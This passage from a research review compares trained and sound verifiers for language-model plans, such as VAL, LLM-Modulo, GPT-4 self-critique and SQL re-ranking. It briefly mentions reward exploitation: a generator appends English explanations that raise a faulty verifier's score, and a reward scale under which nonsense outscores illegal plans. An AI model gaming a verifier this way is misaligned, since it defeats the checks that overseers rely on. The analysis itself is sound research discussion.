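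A trained verifier can make plans worse, as happened when a simpler network that judges steps and links largely in isolation replaced the graph network. The clearest case is GNN4Plan, a planner that itself uses a graph network to choose tools. On HuggingFace, its plans matched the reference 41.2% of the time with no verifier, but only 33.0% after repairs guided by the simpler network. On Multimedia, the figure fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Requiring each repair to raise the score did not prevent this, because the same faulty verifier calculated the score.

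Some of GNNVerifier's improvement is hard to explain as error-finding. Both permitted edits change which tools a plan contains. Yet with ReAct, a planner that builds its plan step by step, the score for choosing the right tools on DailyLife was 96.59 both before and after repair, while exact-match accuracy rose from 45.2% to 76.35%. Similarly, in a version trained without the first stage, the tool score on HuggingFace stayed at 79.60 while accuracy rose from 34.2% to 39.8%. Hao and colleagues attribute the DailyLife gains to corrected dependencies. Another possibility is that the system fixes badly recorded links by rewriting them in a standard form when it processes a plan.

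GNN4Plan is a cleaner test because it follows the graph of compatible tools and made no type errors. The interface check changed none of its results with GPT-4o. GNNVerifier raised accuracy by 2.6 points on HuggingFace, 3.6 on Multimedia, 0.2 on DailyLife and 6.0 on UltraTool. With Alibaba's Qwen3 in place of GPT-4o, the gains were 1.8, 0, 0 and 4.3 points. A trained verifier seems to catch errors that type checks miss, but the benefit is smaller than the main table suggests.

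### Matching a reference is not the same as working

These figures don't show whether the plans work, because nobody ran the tools. A plan can match the reference and still fail when a service is down or a file is in the wrong format. Hao and colleagues mention feedback from real tool calls as a possible next step.

The opposite error is probably more common. If two tools can do the same job, or two independent steps can go in either order, a good plan may differ from the reference and count as wrong. Brahman and colleagues compared human ratings of everyday plans with BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping wording with a reference, and found a correlation of only about 0.06 for overall quality. Tool names leave less room for variation than English sentences do, so exact match should be more informative than BLEU, but it also penalizes good plans that differ from the reference.

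Training makes this bias worse. When Hao and colleagues replace a tool with a similar one, they label the result wrong even if the replacement would have worked. The verifier is also given how often pairs of tools occur together in the reference plans. It can therefore learn the habits of the benchmark's writers, which would raise its exact-match accuracy. Some of the 9.6 points on HuggingFace may come from matching those habits. Finding out how much would require running the plans or having people judge the ones that differ.

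### Verifiers for robots and web pages

Damaging good plans has become a common way to train verifiers for robots as well. *Guardian* (2025) describes planning failures made by substituting the wrong object or destination, putting subtasks in the wrong order, or leaving one out. Verifiers trained this way are only taught errors that the designers thought of. *VerifyLLM* (2025) reports that robot plans from very small language models had, on average, about ten missing actions, seven to ten superfluous ones and more than sixteen ordering errors. GNNVerifier's training data include no superfluous or misordered steps, and its repairs can't delete or move a step. GPT-4o makes far fewer errors than those small models, but there is no reason to expect it to make only the two kinds in GNNVerifier's training data.

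An alternative is to collect mistakes from real generators. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) did this for agents that operate websites. Human experts recorded how to carry out each task. At every step, several language models proposed actions, and those that differed from the expert's became the bad examples. These are more realistic than artificially damaged examples, but some are valid alternatives, such as clicking on a search box before typing instead of typing into it directly. Kim and colleagues used rules to filter out as many of these as they could.

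The verifier first writes a checklist of subgoals for the task, then scores each proposed action by how far the action advances each item. It has to judge single actions because a web agent can't always try a task several times and keep the best attempt. Some actions, such as booking a non-refundable flight, can't be undone.

Web-Shepherd also provides the comparison that PlaSma's ratings lack. On 165 web tasks, Kim and colleagues had an agent propose five actions at each step and let a verifier choose one. The success rates were:

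| Verifier | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
| None, no search | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, untrained, with checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.5% | 39.4% |

The last two rows use the same search, so the search can't explain the difference between them. Success also depended on the final state of the website rather than on resemblance to a reference, which makes this better evidence for training than PlaSma or GNNVerifier provides. The gain with GPT-4o-mini as the agent is 18 tasks, which is fairly convincing. But the untrained judge was a small model from 2024. Current models are much better judges, so the advantage of training may have shrunk.

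The verifier can also generate rules that don't fit the task. Kim and colleagues found checklists that required the agent to use a filter on websites that had none. An agent guided by such a checklist loses credit for not using a filter that doesn't exist.

Sometimes training only makes an existing judge cheaper to run. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter judge of completed web tasks, trained on 12,500 attempts that OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1 had already labelled. The labels add no information beyond GPT-4.1's own judgments. Training a smaller verifier this way makes sense if the larger model costs too much to run, but it doesn't support the claim that training is the only way to get an automatic check.

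For robots, a simulator can supply the labels. In *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026), GPT-4o proposed three plans for moving coloured blocks. A second model predicted how the scene would look after each action, and a trained critic judged whether the predicted result met the goal. The critic learned from simulated scenes in which the blocks' exact positions were known. Someone had in effect written the rules, and training let the critic apply them to camera images, which a program can't do directly.

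The robot succeeded in 50 of 60 trials, up from 32 when it carried out GPT-4o's first plan. Little of that improvement came from better plans, because GPT-4o's first plan was already correct 93.3% of the time. Verification raised this to 100%, a difference of four trials. Most of the improvement came from fewer failed grasps and placements, although the robot used the same movement skills in both conditions. The critic may have favoured plans that were easier to carry out, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Eze and Crick acknowledge that a verifier could help only a little on these tasks. In a harder simulated task with cluttered nuts, success rose from 17% to 58%, but about 38% of the plans the critic accepted still failed.

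Travel plans pose a further difficulty, because a sensible-looking itinerary may include a hotel that doesn't exist. *VeriTrip* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem, in which agents have to gather facts from unstructured web pages instead of a structured interface. A verifier trained on the order and completeness of steps would have to look the hotel up to catch the error.

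## The case for accepting only plans that a sound checker has passed

Subbarao Kambhampati co-wrote the Blocksworld experiment in which a trained verifier removed most of the illegal plans. Less than a year later, he and colleagues argued that a system should return a plan as correct only if a sound checker has passed it. They mention trained verifiers in a footnote, as an option for people who "don't insist on soundness guarantees". The two positions are compatible, because a trained verifier can be useful and still make too many mistakes to rely on when a program could give the right answer.

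Kambhampati and colleagues regard language models as a vast but unreliable memory, good at recalling plans that resemble the ones they have read but bad at working out whether the steps fit together. Other researchers had hoped that a model could at least check its own plans, because checking a plan is easier for a computer than finding one. VAL goes through a plan once, while a planner may have to search through an enormous number of them. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that having an easier task only helps a system that carries out the check, not a model that recalls something resembling a critique.

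They allow one exception, for a model trained on corrections as well as correct answers. Arora and Kambhampati's verifier learned from labelled illegal actions, which is roughly that kind of data. So the argument applies mainly to a model that is only prompted to check a plan, and much less to a trained verifier.

### Language models propose and sound checkers decide

Kambhampati and colleagues call their design LLM-Modulo. It works as a loop:

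1. The language model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. A translation step, often done by a language model, puts the plan into the format that each critic needs.
3. "Hard" critics test correctness. VAL can check preconditions and the goal, and other programs can check timing, resources or a budget. "Soft" critics judge style or the user's preferences, and these may be language models.
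4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system can return it.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again.

Any guarantee comes from the hard critics, while the language model determines how often the system finds a plan. With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, the design solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of problems in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. It solved only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, the version with disguised names, because the model seldom proposed a workable plan. VAL had still passed every plan the system returned.

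A conventional planner can usually attempt a problem if VAL can check plans for it, and Kambhampati and colleagues concede that such a planner is far more efficient when it can solve the problem. Their design pairs a language model with critics, which are easier to combine than planners. For a travel-planning test, they wrote separate critics for hard constraints, such as the budget, and for common-sense ones, such as visiting a variety of attractions. Within ten rounds, the success rate rose to about six times the baseline, which was only 0.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

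*interwhen* (2026) moves the checks inside the model's reasoning. The system looks for markers such as a paragraph break or "But wait", extracts the relevant facts from the reasoning so far, and runs the check as code. If the check fails, the system discards what the model wrote after that point, and the model continues with the error message added to its context. This catches a mistake before the model builds on it, but the check can be wrong if the facts are extracted incorrectly.

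### GPT-4 as its own checker

Two experiments supplied most of the evidence against letting a model check itself. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) used GPT-4 to write and check plans for 100 Blocksworld problems. The checker received the rules, the problem and the plan, but no worked examples. If it rejected the plan, its comments went back to the generator, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with one attempt at each, 55 when it checked its own plans, and 88 when the plan validator VAL checked them.

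Stechly and colleagues extended the test to Mystery Blocksworld and two puzzles. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Both puzzles have simple exact checkers. These are the percentages solved, out of 100 problems in each domain:

| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
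|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound checker: "wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound checker: first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound checker: all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Sound checker, no feedback, 15 tries | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Sound checker, no feedback, 25 tries | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

Self-checking made the results worse everywhere except Blocksworld. The error rates help explain why:

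| | Invalid answers accepted | Valid answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 320 of 3,071 (10.4%) | 213 of 1,029 (20.7%) |
| Graph colouring | 25 of 382 (6.5%) | 113 of 118 (95.8%) |
| Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (18.6%) | 24 of 155 (15.5%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97.1%) |

(The paper also says that GPT-4 judged 359 of the 500 Blocksworld plans correctly, but the counts in this table would make it 412. The figures for the other three domains add up.)

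In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct answer, so it usually discarded a correct first attempt and kept trying. After 15 rounds the system returned the latest attempt, which tended to be worse. Part of the collapse therefore comes from returning the latest attempt when the rounds run out. A system that abstained instead would have solved no more problems, but it would have returned far fewer wrong answers.

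GPT-4's written criticisms were poor too. In graph colouring, they cited links that didn't exist. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong.

### Why the two papers found opposite errors

The two papers seem to disagree about Blocksworld. Valmeekam and colleagues warned about false positives, because GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans (84%) and rejected only one of 55 valid ones. Stechly and colleagues found false positives and false negatives about equally common in Blocksworld, and false negatives were the bigger problem in other domains.

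Most of this difference probably comes from which plans each paper counted. Valmeekam and colleagues scored GPT-4's verdict only on the last plan for each problem. The loop stops when GPT-4 accepts a plan, so most of the last plans were ones it had accepted (92 of 100). The loop ran for 3.48 rounds on average, so GPT-4 judged about 348 plans in all and rejected about 250 that were never counted. If all of those were invalid, it accepted 38 of about 293 invalid plans, or 13%, which is close to the 18.6% in the later paper. The count also leaves out any valid plan that GPT-4 rejected in an earlier round, so one in 55 understates how often it rejects valid plans.

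The 84% is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-4 accepts an invalid plan. But a user sees only the plans that the system returns as correct, and just 54 of those 92 plans were valid, a precision of 59%. With VAL as the verifier, precision would have been 100%.

### Resampling without criticism

The last two rows of the success table come from plain resampling, in which GPT-4 gets the same request each time with no record of earlier attempts. With 25 tries, it beat every form of feedback in three of the four domains. Resampling also takes relatively little compute, because each new prompt in the feedback loop contains all the earlier attempts, so the loop's total text grows with the square of the number of rounds.

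A sound checker makes this possible because extra attempts can't do any harm. It never discards a correct answer or accepts a wrong one, so the share of problems solved can only go up. If each attempt had the same chance p of success, k attempts would solve this share of the problems:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For Blocksworld, with p at 0.4 and 15 attempts, that comes to more than 99.9%, but the actual figure was 68%. GPT-4 evidently solved some problems easily and others hardly ever, and a checker can't help when the generator never writes a valid plan for a problem.

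The Blocksworld results don't really support Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that the content of the feedback makes very little difference. GPT-4 solved 87 of 100 problems when told the first error, compared with 60 when told only that the plan was wrong and 68 with 15 independent tries. Gaps of 19 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance. In the 2023 paper, which tested feedback on 50 problems, pointing out the first error also helped more than saying only that the plan was wrong (86% against 74%). Feedback seems to help in ordinary Blocksworld, where GPT-4 had some grasp of the rules. In the other domains, most of the gain came from having a sound checker and enough attempts.

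### A better prompt and a newer model

These experiments tested a 2023 model that had no training as a verifier, so they provide little evidence about how a verifier trained on thousands of labelled plans would perform. GPT-4's poor performance was also partly due to how the researchers prompted it.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, repeated the self-checking loop with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their prompt includes the PDDL rules and tells the model to do three things for every action: look up the preconditions, check whether they hold, and write out the resulting state. This makes the model imitate VAL's procedure in text. In their best version, the model also sees eight worked examples and the system takes a majority vote over five checks. These are the percentages of problems solved:

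| | One attempt | Self-check with vote | VAL feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 37.8 | 37.3 |

Self-checking helped much more when the prompt gave step-by-step instructions. On a set with up to seven blocks, it raised the success rate from about 56% to 79.5% with the full prompt and no worked examples, but only from 56.1% to 57.5% when the prompt just asked the model to verify the plan by reasoning about it. These results make it hard to maintain that language models cannot check plans at all. The model, like VAL, is running a procedure that someone else wrote for it, which Kambhampati and colleagues might raise as an objection.

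The case for soundness still holds despite this result. The two systems solve almost the same number of small Blocksworld problems, but the loop with VAL detects when it has failed and can abstain. Gemini's remaining errors as a checker were nearly all false positives, so when the self-checking loop fails, it mostly returns an invalid plan marked as correct. A sound checker also had a small part in the best self-checking results, because Bohnet and colleagues used one to make sure that the verdicts in their worked examples were right.

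### What newer models score at checking

Published scores for checking plans don't cover the newest models. In *ACPBench* (2024), a test of the separate skills involved in planning, GPT-4o did worst at judging whether a sequence of actions is a valid plan, answering 52.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a harder version of this test to open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They found that the tasks depend on two distinct abilities. The first, judging which actions are legal, what they change, and where a plan first goes wrong, improved clearly with larger models and with written reasoning. The second, judging whether a fact or an action is reachable at all, hardly improved. If this holds more widely, untrained models are getting better at judging whether a plan is legal, but not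 whether the goal is still reachable after a legal but unwise move.

Huang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier using a model's internal activations could tell valid answers from invalid ones with 66% accuracy, compared with 50% when the model itself was asked. This matches what Emami and colleagues found in fine-tuned planners.

The best recent score comes from a system that combines a language model with a model checker, a program that exhaustively tests formal descriptions. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), the language model translates a plan into a formal description, and the model checker determines whether the plan passes. Accuracy was 95.9% with GPT-5 and about 52% with GPT-4o. The strongest models of 2026 probably do better, but nobody seems to have published their false-positive and false-negative rates.

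However, generators have improved at least as fast. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with no outside help, solved about 97% of problems in a set that includes Mystery Blocksworld, on which GPT-4 had solved 4%. When 97% of plans are correct, a checker that misjudges 4% of them makes more mistakes than there are bad plans to catch. The case for a checker that makes no mistakes therefore gets stronger as generators improve.

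### Sound relative to what?

The GPT-5 result also shows a weakness of sound checking, which is that a sound checker can pass a plan for the wrong problem if the description it receives is wrong. The model checker was exact, but some of GPT-5's translations passed it without fully matching what the plan was meant to do.

According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), the PDDL descriptions that language models write usually follow the notation's grammar, but on one benchmark they described the intended problem only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, as GPT-5 did at translating plans. The expert corrections that Kambhampati and colleagues propose are worth the effort for a warehouse that will use the same domain for years, but for a household plan needed only once, they take more work than checking the plan by hand.

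### Using VAL to train the generator

A sound checker can also improve the generator during training. *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, discussed earlier, uses VAL this way. The model first learns from correct and deliberately faulty plans with explanations. It then writes new plans as a chain of states and actions, and VAL checks every step. VAL's feedback is either a bare verdict on each action or a full account of which preconditions failed. Training uses this feedback to improve first the model's reasoning and then its finished plans. After training, up to 94% of the plans were valid, 66 percentage points more than with the untrained model.

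Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tested whether such gains carry over to new domains. They fine-tuned a small model, Alibaba's 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, using 40,000 training and validation examples from ten planning domains. The model's plans were valid 82.9% of the time on 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains, but never on 500 problems from two domains it hadn't seen.

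They then replaced imitation with a reward from VAL. The model wrote several plans for each problem, and training favoured the ones that scored higher:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid plan | 1 |
| Legal plan that misses the goal | 0.1 |
| Unreadable plan or other failure | 0 |
| Plan with a failed precondition | −0.1 |

This version started from a weaker model, which had trained for one pass through the data in a more compact notation and wrote valid plans 51.9% of the time. Its success rate rose to 80.1% after half a pass with VAL's reward and was 78.1% at the end of the pass. Three passes of imitation alone in the same notation reached 72.2%. Training with VAL's reward therefore improved the success rate more than further imitation did, but it did not save time, because a pass with the reward took about five times as long. Compared with three passes of imitation, it raised success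 in Blocksworld from 4% to 92% but lowered it in a car-parking domain from 62% to 14%.

In the two unseen domains, the score stayed at zero. The model seldom broke a precondition, but it looped or wandered without getting nearer the goal, so a verifier that checked only for illegal moves would have rejected few of its plans. VAL would have correctly rejected all 500, leaving the user without a plan. One small model and two new domains are too little evidence to establish how far such training generalizes, but they do show that training on feedback from a perfect checker doesn't guarantee that the generator learns to plan in general.

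The reward scale may also have held the method back. An unreadable plan scores higher than a readable one with an illegal move, so a model that can't find a legal plan does slightly better by writing nonsense. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, avoid this when training small planners for robots. They give unreadable plans the lowest reward, followed by illegal plans, plans that break a safety rule and safe plans that miss the goal. Within each group, plans that get closer to the goal earn more. Even with a formal checker supplying the rewards, their planners succeeded on only 70.5% to 76.0% of test problems. Training with a sound checker doesn't guarantee that a planner's output is correct, so a guarantee still requires the checker to examine each new plan before the robot acts on it.

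### Learning checks that run as code

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka try to learn the checker itself while keeping it a program. Their system, presented in Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), *AutoPyVerifier*, starts with a language model's answers to a set of tasks, each labelled right or wrong. A second language model writes a few small sets of Python functions, each of which tests one property of an answer. The system then improves these sets by repeating four steps:

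1. Score every set on the labelled answers.
2. Pick the most promising set.
3. Show a language model some of the bad answers that the set accepted and good answers that it rejected, and ask for a diagnosis.
4. Have the model write up to three revised sets.

The score that decides which set to revise next is:

score = F1 + α × exploration − β × number of functions + γ × feasibility

The exploration term favours sets that the system has seldom revised. Feasibility is 1 if the set correctly classifies more than half of the good answers and more than half of the bad ones, and 0 otherwise. This requirement discourages checkers that reject nearly everything, as GPT-4 did in Mystery Blocksworld.

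After 20 revisions, the system keeps one to six functions. Of its four benchmarks, the one closest to planning requires several function calls in a row under constraints. GPT-5.4's first functions had an F1 score of 30.1 on this benchmark, and its revised ones scored 85.1. But Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured this on the same answers that had guided the revisions. When they applied the functions to another model's answers to the same tasks, the first and revised functions both scored 49.7. The score for Gemini 3.1 Pro's functions dropped less, from 96.4 to 74.3. None of the benchmarks uses PDDL, so it is unknown whether the method could recover the rules of a planning domain.

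Learned code of this kind is not sound in the way VAL is. VAL applies the rules of the problem, whereas AutoPyVerifier learns its functions only from labelled examples, so they can match every label and still accept a new bad answer. The whole process is also less predictable than the code. A function gives the same result for the same inputs, but a language model extracts some of those inputs from the answer and may get them wrong.

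The functions do have an advantage over a neural network, because people can read them. Suppose the system learned that in Blocksworld the hand must alternate between lifting and releasing. A person can see that every valid plan has this property, so a function that tests for it will never reject a valid plan. They can also see that the test isn't sufficient, since it would accept the plan that starts by unstacking b4 while b1 is still on top. Once someone has confirmed what such a function tests, it can join the hard critics in LLM-Modulo. Kambhampati and colleagues had already found that language models could write some of the critics for their travel plans. But a complete Blocksworld checker would need functions for all the preconditions and for the goal, and by then someone would have written most of the rules that VAL needs.

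## Does a more accurate verifier produce better plans?

A verifier can be useful without being sound, but it must be accurate enough for how the system uses its scores. Chen and colleagues studied how accurate it must be. Their plans are SQL queries, which retrieve data from a database, and short Python programs that solve mathematics word problems. The results therefore apply only indirectly to stacking blocks or household tasks, though the model builds a query from steps, as it does a plan for those tasks, and one wrong step can ruin it.

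The researchers compared three methods: re-ranking five complete programs, extending the best partial program (tree search), and repeatedly repairing a program (iterative correction). The baseline was greedy generation, in which the generator writes one program without a verifier, choosing the most likely next word each time.

### A verifier with adjustable accuracy

The test questions came with correct answers, so Chen and colleagues could build an artificial verifier and set its error rate themselves. It scores a program in three steps:

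1. Compare the program's output with the correct output to get a score s between 0 and 1. For SQL, s measures how many table cells match in the first five rows. For mathematics, it is 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise.
2. With probability τ, return s.
3. Otherwise, return 1 − s.

At an accuracy (τ) of 1, the verifier is perfect, and at 0.5 its scores are worthless. Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. On SQL, however, the three methods beat greedy generation only once τ reached about 0.8. This is probably because randomly sampled programs are worse on average than the greedy one, so the verifier must be accurate enough to make up the difference.

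Tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction at verifier accuracies up to 80%, then improved sharply at 90% and overtook both. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the verifier was perfect. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other two methods, mainly because it completes every partial program to score it.

Even with perfectly accurate scores, tree search failed on 25 questions that iterative correction got right in Bird, the harder of two sets of database questions. In 12 of them, tree search chose the wrong partial query from several with equal scores. Early in a search, every completed query may be wrong and correctly score 0, so the search has no basis for choosing between partial queries.

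### From better rankings to better answers

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned a real verifier, Meta's CodeLlama-13B, to judge whether a query answers a question. They measured its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it gives the correct query a higher score than a wrong one for the same question. These are the results in per cent on Bird and on Spider, an easier set:

| | Spider, untuned | Spider, tuned | Bird, untuned | Bird, tuned |
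|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 58.2 | 69.7 | 49.4 | 62.1 |
| Top-ranked query correct, fixed candidates | 57.0 | 61.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Final accuracy with re-ranking | 57.5 | 61.5 | 13.3 | 14.3 |
| Greedy generation, no verifier | 62.3 | 62.3 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

Fine-tuning made the verifier much better at comparing queries, but the system still did worse than with no verifier. On Bird, the tuned model ranked about 34 more of the 269 pairs correctly, which put a correct query first for ten more of the 300 questions. When the generator sampled new candidates for the final test, the gain was three questions, which could easily be chance. The gain on Spider, 16 questions out of 400, is more believable, but re-ranking still got three fewer questions right than greedy generation.

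Much of the loss comes from questions where the verifier has nothing useful to choose. A pair exists only if the generator has written both a correct and a wrong query. Even perfect re-ranking solved only 27% of the Bird questions, so most of them probably had no correct candidate among the five.

The verifier may also have rejected every query on Bird, both before and after fine-tuning. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising correct queries and wrong ones, was 46.7% both times. A verifier that rejected every query would have an F1 of zero for the correct ones and 2w/(1 + w) for the wrong ones, where w is the share of queries that are wrong. A macro F1 of 46.7% would then mean that about 88% of the queries were wrong, which is plausible for this generator.

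The verifier may well have rejected everything both before and after fine-tuning. If so, fine-tuning would have improved its ranking without changing any accept-or-reject decisions at the default threshold. This is an inference from one summary figure, but the smaller CodeLlama-7B also scored 46.7% before and after tuning. Such a verifier can still be used for re-ranking, which depends only on the order of the scores, but a filter would return nothing unless someone changed the threshold. On Spider, macro F1 rose from 37.1% to 67.2%, so the decisions did change there.

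### Running the query before judging it

Chen and colleagues looked at 50 Bird pairs that the untuned verifier had ranked wrongly. In half of them it had preferred a query that wouldn't even run. They therefore ran every query first and gave it a score of 0 if it failed. They also showed the verifier the first five rows of each result. Pairwise accuracy rose as follows:

| | Spider, untuned | Spider, tuned | Bird, untuned | Bird, tuned |
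|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query text only | 58.2 | 69.7 | 49.4 | 62.1 |
| Score of 0 if the query fails to run | 78.7 | 83.6 | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| Results shown as well | 83.6 | 88.5 | 79.6 | 85.1 |

Checking whether the query runs helped the untuned model far more than fine-tuning did. The check is sound for the one property it tests, and it requires no training. Fine-tuning still added some improvement, since it can help with queries that run but answer the wrong question. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) uses the same order for scientific reasoning, with an exact symbolic check removing invalid steps before a learned model scores the rest. This also saves computing time, because the exact check takes almost none compared with the learned model.

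With both additions, final accuracy on SQL was:

| Verifier | Spider: re-ranking | Spider: correction | Spider: tree search | Bird: re-ranking | Bird: correction | Bird: tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, untuned | 65.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 21.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| GPT-3.5, untuned | 67.0 | 67.5 | 66.0 | 22.3 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| CodeLlama-13B, tuned | 70.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
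| Perfect (simulated) | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 27.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 |

The Spider re-ranking results are the best evidence for fine-tuning in this experiment. Re-ranking with the tuned verifier solved 19 more questions than with the untuned one and came within three questions of the result with a perfect verifier. On Bird, tree search got slightly worse after tuning, from 22.7% to 21.7%, a difference of only three questions. No real verifier gave iterative correction or tree search a statistically significant advantage over re-ranking. Tree search with the tuned verifier took 266 seconds per Bird question, compared with 16 for re-ranking.

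Pairwise accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing between two good verifiers. With execution results, GPT-3.5 had higher pairwise accuracy than the tuned CodeLlama on both Spider (90.0% against 88.5%) and Bird (89.2% against 85.1%), yet re-ranking with GPT-3.5 solved fewer questions on both. Pairwise accuracy counts every pair equally, but re-ranking depends only on which query is ranked first.

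The GPT-3.5 result also casts doubt on the 90% figure as a target. In the simulation, tree search started to win at about that accuracy, but with GPT-3.5 on Spider it finished a point behind re-ranking. The likely reason is that the artificial verifier makes its mistakes at random, while a real one makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined the verdicts of eight language models on wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, and at least six of the eight accepted a third of those answers. If a verifier accepts one wrong query, it will probably accept similar ones, and a search guided by its scores will tend to find them. Verifier accuracy of 90% therefore seems closer to a minimum for tree search than a guarantee that it will help.

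### How a search throws away a correct answer

With the tuned verifier, re-ranking correctly answered 37 Spider questions that iterative correction got wrong. In 29 of them, the verifier scored a wrong query above a correct one. In 15 of those 29, iterative correction found a correct query, then replaced it in a later round with a wrong one that scored higher.

Iterative correction lost those 37 questions but finished nine behind re-ranking overall, so it must have solved about 28 that re-ranking missed. Revision found new correct queries, but the verifier wasn't accurate enough to keep the old ones.

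A more extreme case occurred with the mathematics problems, where iterative correction with the untuned CodeLlama solved only 10.2%, against 39.4% for greedy generation. When asked to fix a program, the generator often copied it and added an explanation in English. The explanation shared words with the problem, which raised the verifier's score, but the program no longer ran. Rejecting programs that failed to run raised accuracy to 42.2%.

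A better verifier can't fix every failure. Tree search stopped before finding a correct query in half of the 24 Bird questions where it lost to re-ranking. *CA-SQL* (2026) attributes tree search's weakness on hard database questions to a lack of variety among the candidates. If the search keeps producing near-copies of the same wrong query, even a perfect verifier can't select a correct one.

### Newer generators and verifiers

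The absolute scores above are now out of date. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) trained an open model, Kimi-K2.6, on 2,500 database questions with expert-corrected labels. On a fully corrected subset of Bird, the model answered 93.8% correctly with a single greedy query and no verifier, which is about human level. On a version that kept the original ambiguous questions, it reached 91.4% with one query and 93.0% with a vote over 16. As with everyday plans, improving the generator removed much of the need for a verifier.

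Zhu and Choi also cite an audit that found errors in 52% of Bird's development questions, the set from which Chen and colleagues drew their test. Even a perfect verifier in that experiment therefore only matched labels that were often wrong. Comparing results can also mislead, because a wrong query can return the right rows by luck. Zhu and Choi measured a false positive rate of 32.8% when they used matching results as the training reward.

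Trained verifiers still help weaker generators. In *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models* (2026), Tritto, Farano and colleagues had a seven-billion-parameter model write up to 32 queries for each of Bird's 1,534 development questions. Choosing among them with a fine-tuned verifier of the same size answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for a single query. A simple rule that preferred queries which ran and returned something reached 66.0%, and a majority vote over the results reached 67.0%. Unlike the 2024 verifier that judged only query text, this one beat the simpler methods, though by only two to three points. A 14-billion-parameter verifier scored 0.3 points higher, and a 32-billion-parameter one did worse than the original.

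The kind of training seems to matter more than size. In *CAPER*, Ban, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to identify which clause of a query is wrong. When it re-ranked eight queries from each of four commercial models, it beat majority voting by 0.7 to 1.6 points. A verifier trained only on whether the whole query was right often did no better than majority voting. However, their training data included Spider's development questions, which they also used as one of their three tests.

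Some wrong queries are hard to detect even from their results. *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances* (2026) gives the example of a question about which active school district has the highest average reading score. One query returns Palo Alto and another returns Santa Cruz County. Both answers are plausible, so a verifier without access to the underlying data has little basis for choosing between them. The paper proposes giving the verifier a small extract of the database on which the two queries return different results.

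### What happens with more samples

Sampling more candidates makes it likelier that one of them is correct, but the verifier still has to find it. Tritto and colleagues' results on Bird show how quickly the benefit fades:

| Queries sampled | Questions with a correct query among them | Majority vote correct | Trained verifier correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.89% | 63.89% | 63.89% |
| 8 | 76.14% | 66.95% | 68.51% |
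| 32 | 80.57% | 66.95% | 68.90% |

When Tritto and colleagues sampled 32 queries per question instead of eight, the sample included a correct query for 68 more questions, but their verifier picked a correct one for only about six more. They conclude that the verifier makes effective use of larger samples. It did improve while majority voting did not, but the gap between it and a perfect verifier grew from about 8 percentage points to 12. Iyengar proves that when a system picks at random among the candidates its verifier accepts, the success rate on a task levels off at the verifier's precision, however many candidates it samples.

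Search guided by a verifier can solve fewer problems than independent sampling. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared independent sampling with beam search, which scores partial solutions at every step and continues only the best. A problem counted as solved if any finished solution was correct. On grade-school problems, beam search guided by a process reward model was more than 20 points ahead when each method produced one solution, but behind when each produced 16. On harder problems, beam search guided by a verifier that estimated the chance of eventual success had lost its lead when each method produced four solutions, and was about 20 points behind at 32.

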